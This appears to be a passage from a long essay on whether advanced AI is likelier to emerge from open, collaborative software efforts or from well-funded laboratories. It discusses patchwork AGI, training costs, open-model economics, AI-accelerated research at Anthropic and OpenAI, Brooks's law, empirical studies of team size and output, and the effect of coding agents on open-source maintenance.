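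Yudkowsky's point about toasters applies to this model too. If two jobs require mostly the same abilities, it may be cheaper to train one system for both than to build two services. This has been true of language models. The hospital could ask a single model to find the texts, write the training code and check the translations, and might well find that the model can already translate the language. Many of the specialised services that companies sell are one general model with different instructions or a little fine-tuning.

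Drexler's account of AI research has held up better. Laboratories use models to write code, produce training data and test other models, and they improve the next model without any model altering its own weights. But this happens largely inside a few companies, and Drexler's argument does not require the services to have different owners. A laboratory could use an open-source testing tool as one of the services to speed up the process and still keep the resulting model to itself.

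### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's services are developed deliberately. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence could also appear without anybody planning it. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that a group of cooperating agents may reach this level before any single agent does.

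Proponents of this view give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to search for company filings and market news. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trend. The first agent then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. With enough agents, and enough ways for them to find each other, the same division of labour might cover almost everything people do.

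The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of individual models. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model may solve very hard scientific problems but fail at easy ones, and that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. This is out of date, since by late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One such model, given a search tool and a way to run code, can fill all four roles in the financial example. Jensen Huang was talking about a single model when he declared in September that AGI had arrived.

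This is the most serious problem for the hypothesis, because it concerns where general ability appears first. If the individual agents are already general, connecting them may produce something more capable, but it isn't what makes them general. Patchwork AGI could still come first if a group of agents fills the gaps in the best models sooner than the next model does, but each new model that fills some of those gaps leaves less for the group to add.

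Tomašev and colleagues also argue that specialists will multiply because they are cheap. Most tasks don't need a frontier model, so businesses will choose something cheaper that is good enough. This is probably right about what businesses will buy, but a cheap agent that reads invoices as well as a frontier model saves money without giving the network a new ability. The network gains an ability only when a specialist is better than the general models at its task, as Stockfish is at chess. A general model can use Stockfish as a tool, but the model still accounts for most of the range of tasks the two can do together.

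To work together, agents need a common way to exchange requests. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) lets a program publish a list of its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. A model reads the list, writes a request in the agreed form and gets the result back. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) does something similar for agents that hand whole tasks to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents. The protocols avoid the barrier Yudkowsky described, because agents exchange only requests and results and don't need to read each other's weights. But a protocol can't guarantee good results. An agent that advertises expertise in tax law may still get the law wrong.

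Checking results costs money, which affects how large the network can grow. Tomašev and colleagues expect few connections while agents are expensive to set up and coordinate, and a very rapid increase if standards bring these costs close to zero. Suppose extracting the figures from a company filing costs ten cents with a frontier model and two cents with a specialist. A buyer who trusts the specialist saves eight cents. If the only way to check its work is to have the frontier model repeat the job, the buyer pays twelve cents, two more than using the frontier model alone. In 2008 Yudkowsky explained human unemployment in much the same way, saying that an unreliable worker has to be trained, watched and checked.

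Agents that are copies of one model can coordinate more easily, which Tomašev and colleagues list as an advantage that AI groups have over human ones. But copies share the same strengths and weaknesses, and the hypothesis depends on agents that make up for each other's gaps. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, shows the difficulty. More than a million agents registered within days, and they debated philosophy and drafted a constitution. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AI governance*, pointed out that nearly all of them were the same Claude model running in the same harness. Apparent agreement among them could just be one model's tendencies repeated many times, so she did not count Moltbook as a patchwork AGI.

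Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by its ability to routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They think it might emerge gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. It could include people, so long as they did only narrow jobs and the agents set the goals. However, a group could solve more tasks than its members simply because it uses more computing, since ten agents working for an hour use ten times as much as one. To show that combining the agents is responsible, researchers have to give the best single agent the same tools and total computing as the group, which experiments on groups of agents do not always do.

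*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a related claim that is easier to test. The paper uses two kinds of questions about cause and effect. Some are about what people have observed, such as whether patients who take a drug recover more often. Others are counterfactual, such as whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug. Frontier models score at least 96% on the measure used for the first kind and between 20% and 75% for the second. The paper predicts that better training alone will not bring the two scores within ten points of each other, but that an outside layer that checks and manages an unchanged model's reasoning should close most of the gap. If this prediction holds, it will be good evidence that coordination adds something training does not. But the layer could be wrapped around a single model, so the result would be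 weak evidence about networks of different specialists.

Tomašev and colleagues mainly argue that safety researchers should prepare for patchwork AGI. Their argument does not require it to be the most likely outcome. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, also takes up the hypothesis as a precaution, because checking each agent separately may miss what the agents can do together. This precaution is sensible even if a single model reaches general ability first, because such models will also work in groups. The same reasoning is weaker support for a forecast that AGI will emerge from many agents. The hypothesis also does not favour open software in particular, since the agents could all be closed services that communicate through public protocols.

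### FRDCSA

Long before these protocols existed, a small project called FRDCSA (Formalized Research Database: Cluster, Study and Apply) tried to assemble AI from free software. Its founder, Andrew John Dougherty, has worked on it since around 2000. It is one of the purest attempts at collaged software. According to the project's statement of its motives, the best way to make a system more capable is to collect the best software others have written. Because nobody knows in advance which programs will be useful, the project aims to collect all of them, then test and rate them.

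Dougherty based this on a result from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Roughly, a computer needs longer programs to do more complex tasks, so an AI with many abilities must be large. He recognised that size alone was not sufficient. Modern models meet the size requirement, but they became large through training rather than by collecting programs.

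In a 2010 grant application to the Perl Foundation, which supports the programming language Perl, Dougherty described how FRDCSA collected software. A program searched websites for useful software, a classifier sorted the results by subject, and another tool partly automated packaging them for Debian, a version of Linux. FRDCSA also had more than 1,700 Perl modules of its own, at various stages of completion, including wrappers that connected outside programs. The modules depended heavily on each other, lacked documentation and had only about 2% of the tests they needed. Dougherty asked for about $2,250 to help release them. A reader replied that the proposal was too vague to show how good or useful the toolkit was. The project's website, last updated in November 2023, links to its code and to an application called the Free Life Planner.

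A project as small and poorly funded as FRDCSA can't show that the approach is hopeless, but its difficulties are instructive. The project claimed that its system could solve every problem its programs were designed to solve. That is true if someone knows which program to use and how to give it the right input. A new problem may require combining several programs, and 1,700 modules can be paired in about 1.4 million ways. Most pairs are useless, so the system needs a way to find the useful ones and write the glue code to connect them.

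Language models can now do much of this work. A programmer who took up Dougherty's idea today could have a model read each package's documentation, choose the packages that suit a problem and connect them. This would make the collection far more useful than it was in 2010, though the model would do most of the reasoning about any problem that the packages did not already solve.

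## The view that well-funded laboratories lead and open projects follow

Somebody has to train the language model that would sort through a collection like Dougherty's, and training a leading one is very expensive. Many people therefore expect advanced AI to come from a few rich laboratories. They don't deny that open projects produce good software, but they think the laboratories have far more of the scarce resources, above all computation, and that open projects will mostly reproduce what the laboratories have already done.

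### Ability from computation

The historical case for this view comes from Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers usually treated the available computation as fixed, so they tried to improve their programs by building in human knowledge. This often helped at first, but computation kept getting cheaper, and before long a simpler program using much more of it would do better. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Cyc, with its million handwritten statements, is the sort of project Sutton was warning against.

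Language models made the effect of scale measurable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly as training compute rose. When model size and data grew in the right proportions, the loss L was roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, an 11% fall, and the next 11% takes ten times as much again. Later research changed the details, but companies have kept paying, because a small fall in loss can bring a large improvement in what a model can do. The curve is discouraging for anyone with a small budget, since doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%.

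Sutton's lesson alone does not favour laboratories, because cheaper computation helps everybody. In 2012, three academics with two graphics chips led the field of computer vision. Laboratories gain an advantage only if frontier spending rises much faster than prices fall, as it has since then.

### What a frontier model costs

In all of 2023 Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to $433 million. Between July and September 2026 alone it was almost $10 billion, according to *AI scaling*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a full year's spending would be about ninety times the 2023 total. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they don't show the cost of training one model.

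Leading laboratories rarely publish what their models cost to train, or the training compute from which outsiders could work it out. A reasonable guess for the largest models of 2026 is 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly in line with the long-run trend. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 79,000 years to do this, so 200,000 chips would need almost five months. At a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, training would cost about 1.4 billion dollars. On the same assumptions, training a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 15 trillion tokens would cost about 13 million dollars.

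The second figure is surprisingly low, partly because it again leaves out failed runs and salaries. Even so, governments spend much more than 13 million dollars on research computers. Cost is a much smaller obstacle to a public model of K3's size than to a frontier model.

Commercial success also helps to pay for the next model. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 when he wrote. Popularity does not help a free model in the same way. New Linux users run it on computers they already own, and a few fix bugs, but new users of a large free model need more chips, which somebody has to pay for.

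Jerry Davis, a professor of business administration, argues in *Will the AI revolution be democratized?* (2026) that even OpenAI and Anthropic needed so much capital and computing that they had little choice but to work with older giants such as Google and Microsoft. Davis cites the Swiss model Apertus as a sign that another route exists. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a model in the open, but it is far from the frontier.

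### Why open models differ from Linux

Every later version of a program can keep the good code already written, so each contributor to Linux starts from everything that earlier ones added. Trained models don't accumulate improvements in the same way. Suppose a contributor to Olmo, the open model from Ai2, finds a better way to filter the training data. Ai2 can easily merge her code, but the published weights don't change until Ai2 pays for more training. Developers can sometimes save money by continuing to train an existing model, and open weights let outsiders do this too. But a larger model or a new design usually has to be trained from scratch.

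In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue that the public gets less from an open model than from earlier open software. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. NumPy, a free library for numerical work, comes close, since anyone with an ordinary computer can run it. A model's weights are also free to copy, but they are useless without chips to run them on. Tan and colleagues compare this to a library with so many books that readers have to hire a guide to find one, which leaves those who cannot afford a guide with little use for the free books.

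They also describe how the company that serves a model collects valuable data. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. She rejects the first attempt, pastes in an error message and accepts the second. If the company can train on this exchange, it gets an example it would otherwise have to pay somebody to make. Programmers could use an open harness such as OpenHands instead, but Tan and colleagues say that running the best models through one costs several times as much as the companies' own subscriptions.

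Records of how people use open models are scattered among the many companies that run them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, one of these companies, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI handled through its API at the end of March. So open models get plenty of use, but whoever trains the next one may see little of the feedback, because sharing it is legally risky and many hosts have no agreement to do so.

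This problem is worse for volunteers than for a company such as Moonshot, which sells access to its models and can learn from its customers. User feedback also matters less for skills that a program can check. A developer can train a model on mathematics problems without any users by rewarding correct answers, although this still takes a lot of chips.

Download counts give some idea of who makes the open models people use. In January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, had 900,000, and Olmo 3 7B had 170,000. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that open projects depend on rich companies. The counts are weak evidence of what open projects can build, since Pythia was an old model made for studying how training works.

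One exception is LAION, a non-profit that trained models connecting text with pictures and sound. According to Tan and colleagues, one of whom works at LAION, these models matched or beat similar closed models when they came out. The sound model had 14 million downloads a month. LAION had access to public supercomputers, so a community could compete when someone else supplied the computing, at least in building models much smaller than today's leading language models.

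Public money has not yet done the same for large language models. European countries split theirs among models for their own languages, which left no project with enough compute for a frontier model. Twenty institutions have since combined in OpenEuroLLM, which has over 10 million hours of chip time on four supercomputers. At the chip speed used in the earlier calculations, that would give about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In theory, this is enough to train one model like K3.1 Pro, but it is only about a seventieth of the guess for a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM has mostly released small models so far. Tan and colleagues, who want governments to pay for running open models as well as training them, call the quality of OpenEuroLLM's models unremarkable compared with families such as Kimi.

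### Using AI to build better AI

Laboratories can also use their newest models for AI research before anyone outside has them. The best evidence of how much this helps comes from METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

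Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

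METR's researchers guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports two of METR's other caveats. The speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own.

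The finding about compute complicates the argument from scale. Anthropic's models still need enormous training runs, but the extra speed came from other sources, mostly AI doing research. Such research also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, even the median comes to $600,000.

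According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the agents' abilities may have grown more slowly than their success rates. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company also said that overall progress would probably be slower than such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

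Outsiders can rent similar agents once a company releases them, or run K3 on their own chips. A laboratory's advantage is therefore how much better its internal models are than these, together with the money to run many agents at once and test their ideas. Renting may also come with restrictions. Tan and colleagues note, for instance, that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models.

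Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had a commercial reason to say this, but it is also some evidence that rivals lack useful methods as well as chips.

Faster progress also widens the gap in ability between a laboratory and an open project that follows it at a fixed delay. If the laboratory doubles its speed and the project stays six months behind, the gap in ability doubles. If the missing abilities include AI research, the project may find it hard to stay even six months behind, unless it can rent or download tools nearly as good as the laboratory's.

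### What openness does to a race

Laboratories could share their methods, which would help others catch up. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, analysed this in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017). He thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term. He was less sure about the long term, because sharing source code and science could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be a developer that had rejected any safety method that takes time or limits performance.

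A laboratory that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first. If publishing its methods has cut its lead to two months, the same tests would put it four months behind, so it may skip them. Bostrom feared that developers in such a race would accept a higher risk of catastrophe. He still thought openness about safety methods and developers' goals was plausibly good in the short and long term, and he did not favour secrecy in general.

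This is a reason to expect sharing to speed up the followers and put pressure on the leader, but not to expect the followers to win. Even if everybody has the same methods, the developer with the most computing power still has an advantage. The safety argument also assumes that a developer would use a long lead to be cautious, whereas Hibbard worried that it would use sole control of advanced AI for its own benefit.

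Secrecy has not kept closed companies from racing each other, although publishing their methods might make the race closer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. At the time, METR was in Anthropic's offices gathering the data that showed the company was speeding up.

### Why companies give models away

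Many companies have good reasons to publish their models, even though training them is expensive. Bostrom notes that firms do open research partly to build their own skills and keep up with the state of the art. A company can also profit from a free model by selling something else that uses it. Tan and colleagues point out that when models become cheaper to run, more of the profit goes to the companies that build applications.

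A free model can also hurt competitors. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, models will become interchangeable and the leading laboratories will lose their profit margins. A company in third or fourth place may welcome this. It gives up little by publishing a model that few people would have paid for, and it gains users. Moonshot's licence for K3 lets it publish the model and still bargain with large firms that sell access to it.

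Companies' reasons for releasing open models can disappear. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open family, as the company turns to closed models. A developer that takes the lead has more to sell, and so less reason to give its models away. Self-interest can therefore lead companies behind the frontier to keep releasing good open-weight models, but it gives little reason to expect the first advanced AI to be open.

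### The falling cost of a given ability

A stronger reply is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses the term "effective compute" for progress from larger training runs and better methods combined. As a simple formula,

E = A × C

where C is the actual compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, compared with older ones. If a new model uses twice the compute and its methods need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen fourfold. A fixed ability needs a fixed E, so the actual compute it requires, E/A, falls as methods improve.

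Suppose better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that costs 1.4 billion dollars now would cost about 470 million next year and 17 million in four years, an amount a public project could pay. Running models is also getting more efficient. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Each unit of computing therefore did almost 1.8 times as much work.

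Followers also save on discovery because they don't have to pay for all the experiments that failed. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and others then work out how it was done and copy it, taking less time with each generation. They can do this partly by distillation, training one model on another's output.

If advanced AI requires a fixed amount of effective compute, open projects should eventually be able to build it, even if they never catch the leaders. More efficient methods make it cheaper to build, but the laboratories use them too, on far more chips, so open projects don't become more likely to build it first. The order could change if outsiders found a method so much better that a small budget beat a large one, as the Toronto team did in 2012. If they published it, though, the laboratories could adopt it within months, and the open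 projects would need another such idea to stay ahead.

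## Whether more contributors mean faster progress

An open project can draw on far more people than any laboratory employs. Curtis argued for shared code because he expected a single free codebase to improve faster as more people joined. Programmers have had reason to doubt this since the 1970s, because people who work on the same program also take up each other's time.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system and wrote about the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He pointed out that any number of people can share the work of reaping wheat, because they don't need to talk to each other, but bearing a child takes nine months however many women are available. Most programming falls in between. People can divide it up, but they have to keep explaining their parts to each other, and some of it, such as debugging, has to happen in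 order.

If every pair of people on a project must coordinate, n people have

n(n − 1)/2

paths of communication between them. That is 45 paths for 10 people and 4,950 for 100, so ten times as many people have 110 times as many paths. Suppose that each colleague takes up 1% of a person's time. Ten people then do the work of about nine, and 50 do the work of about 25. A hundred people do the work of one, because each spends 99% of the time coordinating.

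New people also need training. Brooks imagined three people with four months to do twelve person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months, which leaves nine person-months to do in two months, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, and only the other two make progress. At least seven person-months of work are then left for five people with one month to go, so the project is about as late as it would have been without the newcomers. Brooks summed this up, "oversimplifying outrageously", as the law that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The law is about late projects and doesn't imply that a large team always gets less done than a small one.

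### What modules change

The entry for *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, warns that the law does not fully describe open development. One reason is that few projects need every pair of people to talk. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, each team has 45 internal communication paths, and the ten team leaders have another 45 among themselves. The total is 495, a tenth of the 4,950 paths needed if everyone talked to everyone else. This works if each team builds a module whose interface stays fixed, so that nobody outside the team has to follow what happens inside it.

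Open projects often need even fewer communication paths. Someone who fixes a bug in vLLM deals mainly with whoever reviews the fix and never contacts most other contributors. But nearly all the remaining paths lead to the same few maintainers.

Modules also let people try more ideas. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) borrowed the idea of an option from finance. A new version of a module is an option because the project can adopt it if it is better and otherwise keep the old one.

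Suppose the quality of a system varies between attempts according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a team builds the whole system k times and keeps the best one, its expected quality is σQ(k) above the average, where Q(k) is the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five attempts, the expected gain is about 1.16σ.

Now divide the same system into N modules that contribute equally and independently to its quality. Each module has a standard deviation of σ/√N, because the variances of independent parts add up. If the project keeps the best of k versions of every module, its total expected gain is

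N × (σ/√N) × Q(k) = √N × σQ(k)

With nine modules and five tries at each, the gain is about 3.5 standard deviations, compared with about 1.2 for five tries at an undivided system. Building 45 modules takes roughly as much work as building five whole systems. The modular project does better because it can combine the best version of each module, which amounts to choosing among 5⁹, or almost two million, possible systems.

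Having more people attempt the same undivided system helps much less. Increasing the number of attempts from five to a hundred raises the expected gain from 1.2 standard deviations to only 2.5. A large crowd is therefore most useful when the work has many separate parts.

The calculation assumes that people can test each module separately and that the best version of one module doesn't depend on the others. This fails when modules interact. A change to a neural network's design may help at one training speed and hurt at another, so researchers have to test combinations, and testing all two million is impossible. The square-root advantage then shrinks and can disappear. The calculation also leaves out the cost of dividing the system into modules, which Clark and Baldwin subtract from the value of the options.

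According to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), product designers are thought to favour modular designs when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. Modular design suits a collection of programming tools better than a frontier model, whose makers care a great deal about overall performance.

Modules may also attract contributors. In the theoretical model in *The Architecture of Participation* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006), developers have more reason to join a project, and less reason to wait for others to do the work, when its code is modular. Two developers who need the same two modules can each write one and exchange them, which they could not do if the program were a single block.

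### What researchers have measured

Two groups with ties to ETH Zurich used GitHub records to test how output changes with team size, and reached opposite conclusions. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew faster than the number of developers. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found that it grew much more slowly than the team. The comparison below draws partly on *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply to the second group.

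| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, a random sample, with 5 to 1,678 contributors | 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 contributors |
| Output | Commits, or recorded changes, in five days | Characters changed in seven days |
| Team | Developers active in the same five days | Everyone who contributed in the previous 295 days |
| Effect of doubling the team | About 2.5 times the output | About 1.1 times the output |

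Sornette and colleagues suggested two explanations for their result. One change can prompt another, as when somebody adds a feature and somebody else fixes a bug in it. Alternatively, a few developers may produce far more than everyone else, so a larger group is more likely to include one of them, even if people don't make each other more productive. The same pattern could also come from busy weeks before a release, when more developers turn up and each does more.

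Maillart and Sornette argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of project. In their data, the extra gain faded once more than about 30 to 50 developers were active, and Scholtes's group had deliberately picked large projects. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying each group's method to the other's projects. With Scholtes's method, output grew more slowly than team size in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample. With Sornette's method, output grew faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. The disagreement therefore came more from the methods than from the projects.

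Gut and Goldman found a problem in each method. Sornette's group appeared to have kept only the periods in which the relationship was statistically significant, which tends to remove periods when team size made little difference. Among the projects in both samples, output grew more slowly than the team in 4 with this filter and in 30 without it. Scholtes's group had included the earliest days of each project, when a developer may upload years of earlier work at once, which looks like a large burst of output from a very small team. When Gut and Goldman left out the first 330 days, output grew faster than the team in 76 projects, up from 29.

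These corrections removed only about half of the disagreement. Some of the rest may come from how the groups defined a team, a question Gut and Goldman left for later research. Suppose a project has five regular developers, and a hundred other people each sent one small fix during the past ten months. Scholtes's method counts a team of 105, while Sornette's might count six in a typical week. The hundred occasional contributors make the larger team look unproductive, even if they barely slow the regular developers down.

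*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) is the best of these studies, although three of its four authors had also worked on the Scholtes study. The researchers chose 201 active projects across ten size bands, from a handful of people to more than a thousand, so that small projects would not dominate the sample. They also identified developers who used several names. Doubling a team reduced average output per member by 22% to 30% when the researchers held constant the number of colleagues whose code each person edited and the share of each person's edits made to other people's code. A doubled team would therefore still produce 40% to 56% more in total.

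Gote and colleagues also found that developers produced much less when they spent more of their time editing other people's code. This would fit the idea that modules help by letting people work mainly on code they know. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per person, so it is a poor guide to how any particular project will do.

More contributors probably increase an open project's output, but usually less than proportionally once it has more than a few dozen active people. However, these studies measure output by volume of code, so a five-line change that makes a model learn twice as fast counts for less than a routine reformatting of the documentation. Progress towards advanced AI could therefore be faster or slower than we would expect from these numbers.

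### How few people do most of the work

A project with a thousand contributors usually depends on a small number of them. According to Maillart and Sornette, earlier research found that a core team may write up to 90% of a project's code. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated the value of widely used open-source software as what companies would have to spend if it did not exist. They attributed 96% of this value to 5% of the developers.

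Use is also concentrated in a very small share of projects. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10 million of GitHub's roughly 125 million repositories had ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a "like". In the paper's data, fewer than 400,000 projects had ever been a dependency of another project. Counting everyone who has published code therefore greatly overstates the effort behind the software people rely on.

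This helps a laboratory, which doesn't have to match the whole crowd if it can hire a few hundred of the best contributors. But nobody knows in advance who they are. An open project lets anyone try, and the exceptional contributors become known through their work. Small contributions can also be useful when others do most of the building. Gut and Goldman describe a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, which found higher productivity when a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional changes from the rest.

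### What coding agents change

Coding agents let many more people write software, but they also make it easier to propose a change than to judge whether it is good. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that by the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions that American contributors added to GitHub. Developers who adopted AI made only 3.6% more contributions per quarter. These figures predate agents that can complete long tasks on their own, so they probably understate the current effect.

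Some of the additional work falls to maintainers. According to Koren and colleagues, the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices, said that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated junk. Volunteers spent hours checking vulnerabilities that did not exist. *AI Agents Could Make Free Software Matter Again*, a 2026 essay, describes a similar flood of poor contributions to Ghostty, a program for typing commands. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, considered refusing all outside changes, then began requiring newcomers to have someone vouch for them.

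More contributions can slow a project down. Suppose a maintainer can review ten changes a day, and ten arrive, five of them good. She accepts those five. Now suppose agents raise the number to forty a day, eight of them good. If she can't tell which are good without reading them, she reviews ten at random and accepts about two.

Companies have had the same problem within their own teams. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that a single request to an agent could rewrite large parts of a program before anyone had examined the previous version, and that problems connecting the parts grew much faster than the number of visible features. "Vibe coding" means asking an AI for software and accepting the result while reading little or none of the code.

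Newer agents write better code, and maintainers can use agents to review it. This should reduce the time maintainers spend on fabricated bugs and broken changes. They will still have to decide whether a project should have a feature and who will look after it in five years.

### Whether agents will starve open source

Koren and colleagues worry instead that agents could remove people's reasons for publishing code. They point to Tailwind, a popular free toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator said that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although more people than ever were using Tailwind, and that revenue was down by close to 80%. People used to discover the paid products while reading the documentation, but they don't see those products when an agent reads it for them.

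In their model, a developer pays to build a program, finds out how good it is, and publishes it only if the expected reward from users covers the cost of sharing and maintaining it. The reward may be money, reputation or a job offer. Agents make existing programs easier to use, which lowers the cost of building new ones. If developers use agents but ordinary users still deal with projects directly, people start more projects and the average quality of published software rises.

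The result changes when users rely on agents too. Let v be the share of use that goes through agents, and suppose that this use brings the developer no reward. The reward per user then falls to (1 − v) of its former level, and in the model the number of published programs falls in the same proportion. If v is 70%, the number falls by 70%, while the cost of developing a program falls by only about 12%, far too little to offset the loss. With the parameter values in Koren and colleagues' example, users in the model end up about 36% worse off overall, even though the agents themselves are useful.

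The reward per user could fall by at most about 11% without reducing the number of people developing software. In the 70% case, use through agents would have to reward developers at least 84% as much as direct use does. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share subscription revenue with the developers whose packages their agents use, much as music services pay musicians.

The alarming result depends heavily on the assumption that developers earn nothing from use through agents and have no other income. This may describe Tailwind fairly well, but it fits PyTorch and vLLM poorly, because companies support them to meet the needs of their own products. Koren and colleagues cite a survey-based estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mostly as employees' time. The libraries most important to AI therefore look safer than the thousands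 of small packages around them.

The model also assumes that human labour remains essential and accounts for two thirds of the inputs to new software. If agents can do most of that labour, the cost of writing a program could fall by much more than 12%. Fewer people might then publish packages, but that would matter less because users could have an agent write what they need. This would weaken the case for a shared codebase in a different way, since many people might privately rebuild what one of them could have published.

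### Free software for people who can't program

*AI Agents Could Make Free Software Matter Again* gives the more hopeful view. Its author wanted a button to save a Twitter post as a labelled task in Sunsama, a closed to-do application. Sunsama offered no official way for other programs to create tasks, although users had been asking for one since 2019. An agent eventually got the button working, but the author had to host a small server, store his Sunsama password on it and rely on an unofficial connection that a stranger had worked out.

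If Sunsama and the phone's operating system had been free software, he argues, the agent could have read the source code and made the change in ten minutes. Ten minutes is a guess, but the general point is a good one. Stallman's freedom to study and change a program was of little practical use to people who could not read code, but now they can describe the change they want and an agent can make it.

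Having agents alter people's own copies of free software could make it much more valuable to them without making it improve much faster. If a million people each change a to-do application this way, they create a million private versions. Other people benefit only when somebody publishes a change, and most users get it only if a maintainer accepts it. The essay acknowledges the danger that agents will consume maintainers' work without supporting them.

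Better interfaces could ease this bottleneck. In *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*, Marron (2026) points out that current practice relies on people to write thorough tests and review code carefully, which they find tedious and often do badly. He proposes a programming language in which each component's interface specifies more exactly what the component needs and what it may do. For example, if an instruction says to wait for a "duration" of 500, an agent has to guess whether that means seconds or milliseconds. If the interface specifies milliseconds, a program can catch a wrong guess before a maintainer has to. Automatic tests already do much of the checking for Stockfish, though few programs have as clear a measure of success as winning at chess.

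### Which parts of AI development divide well

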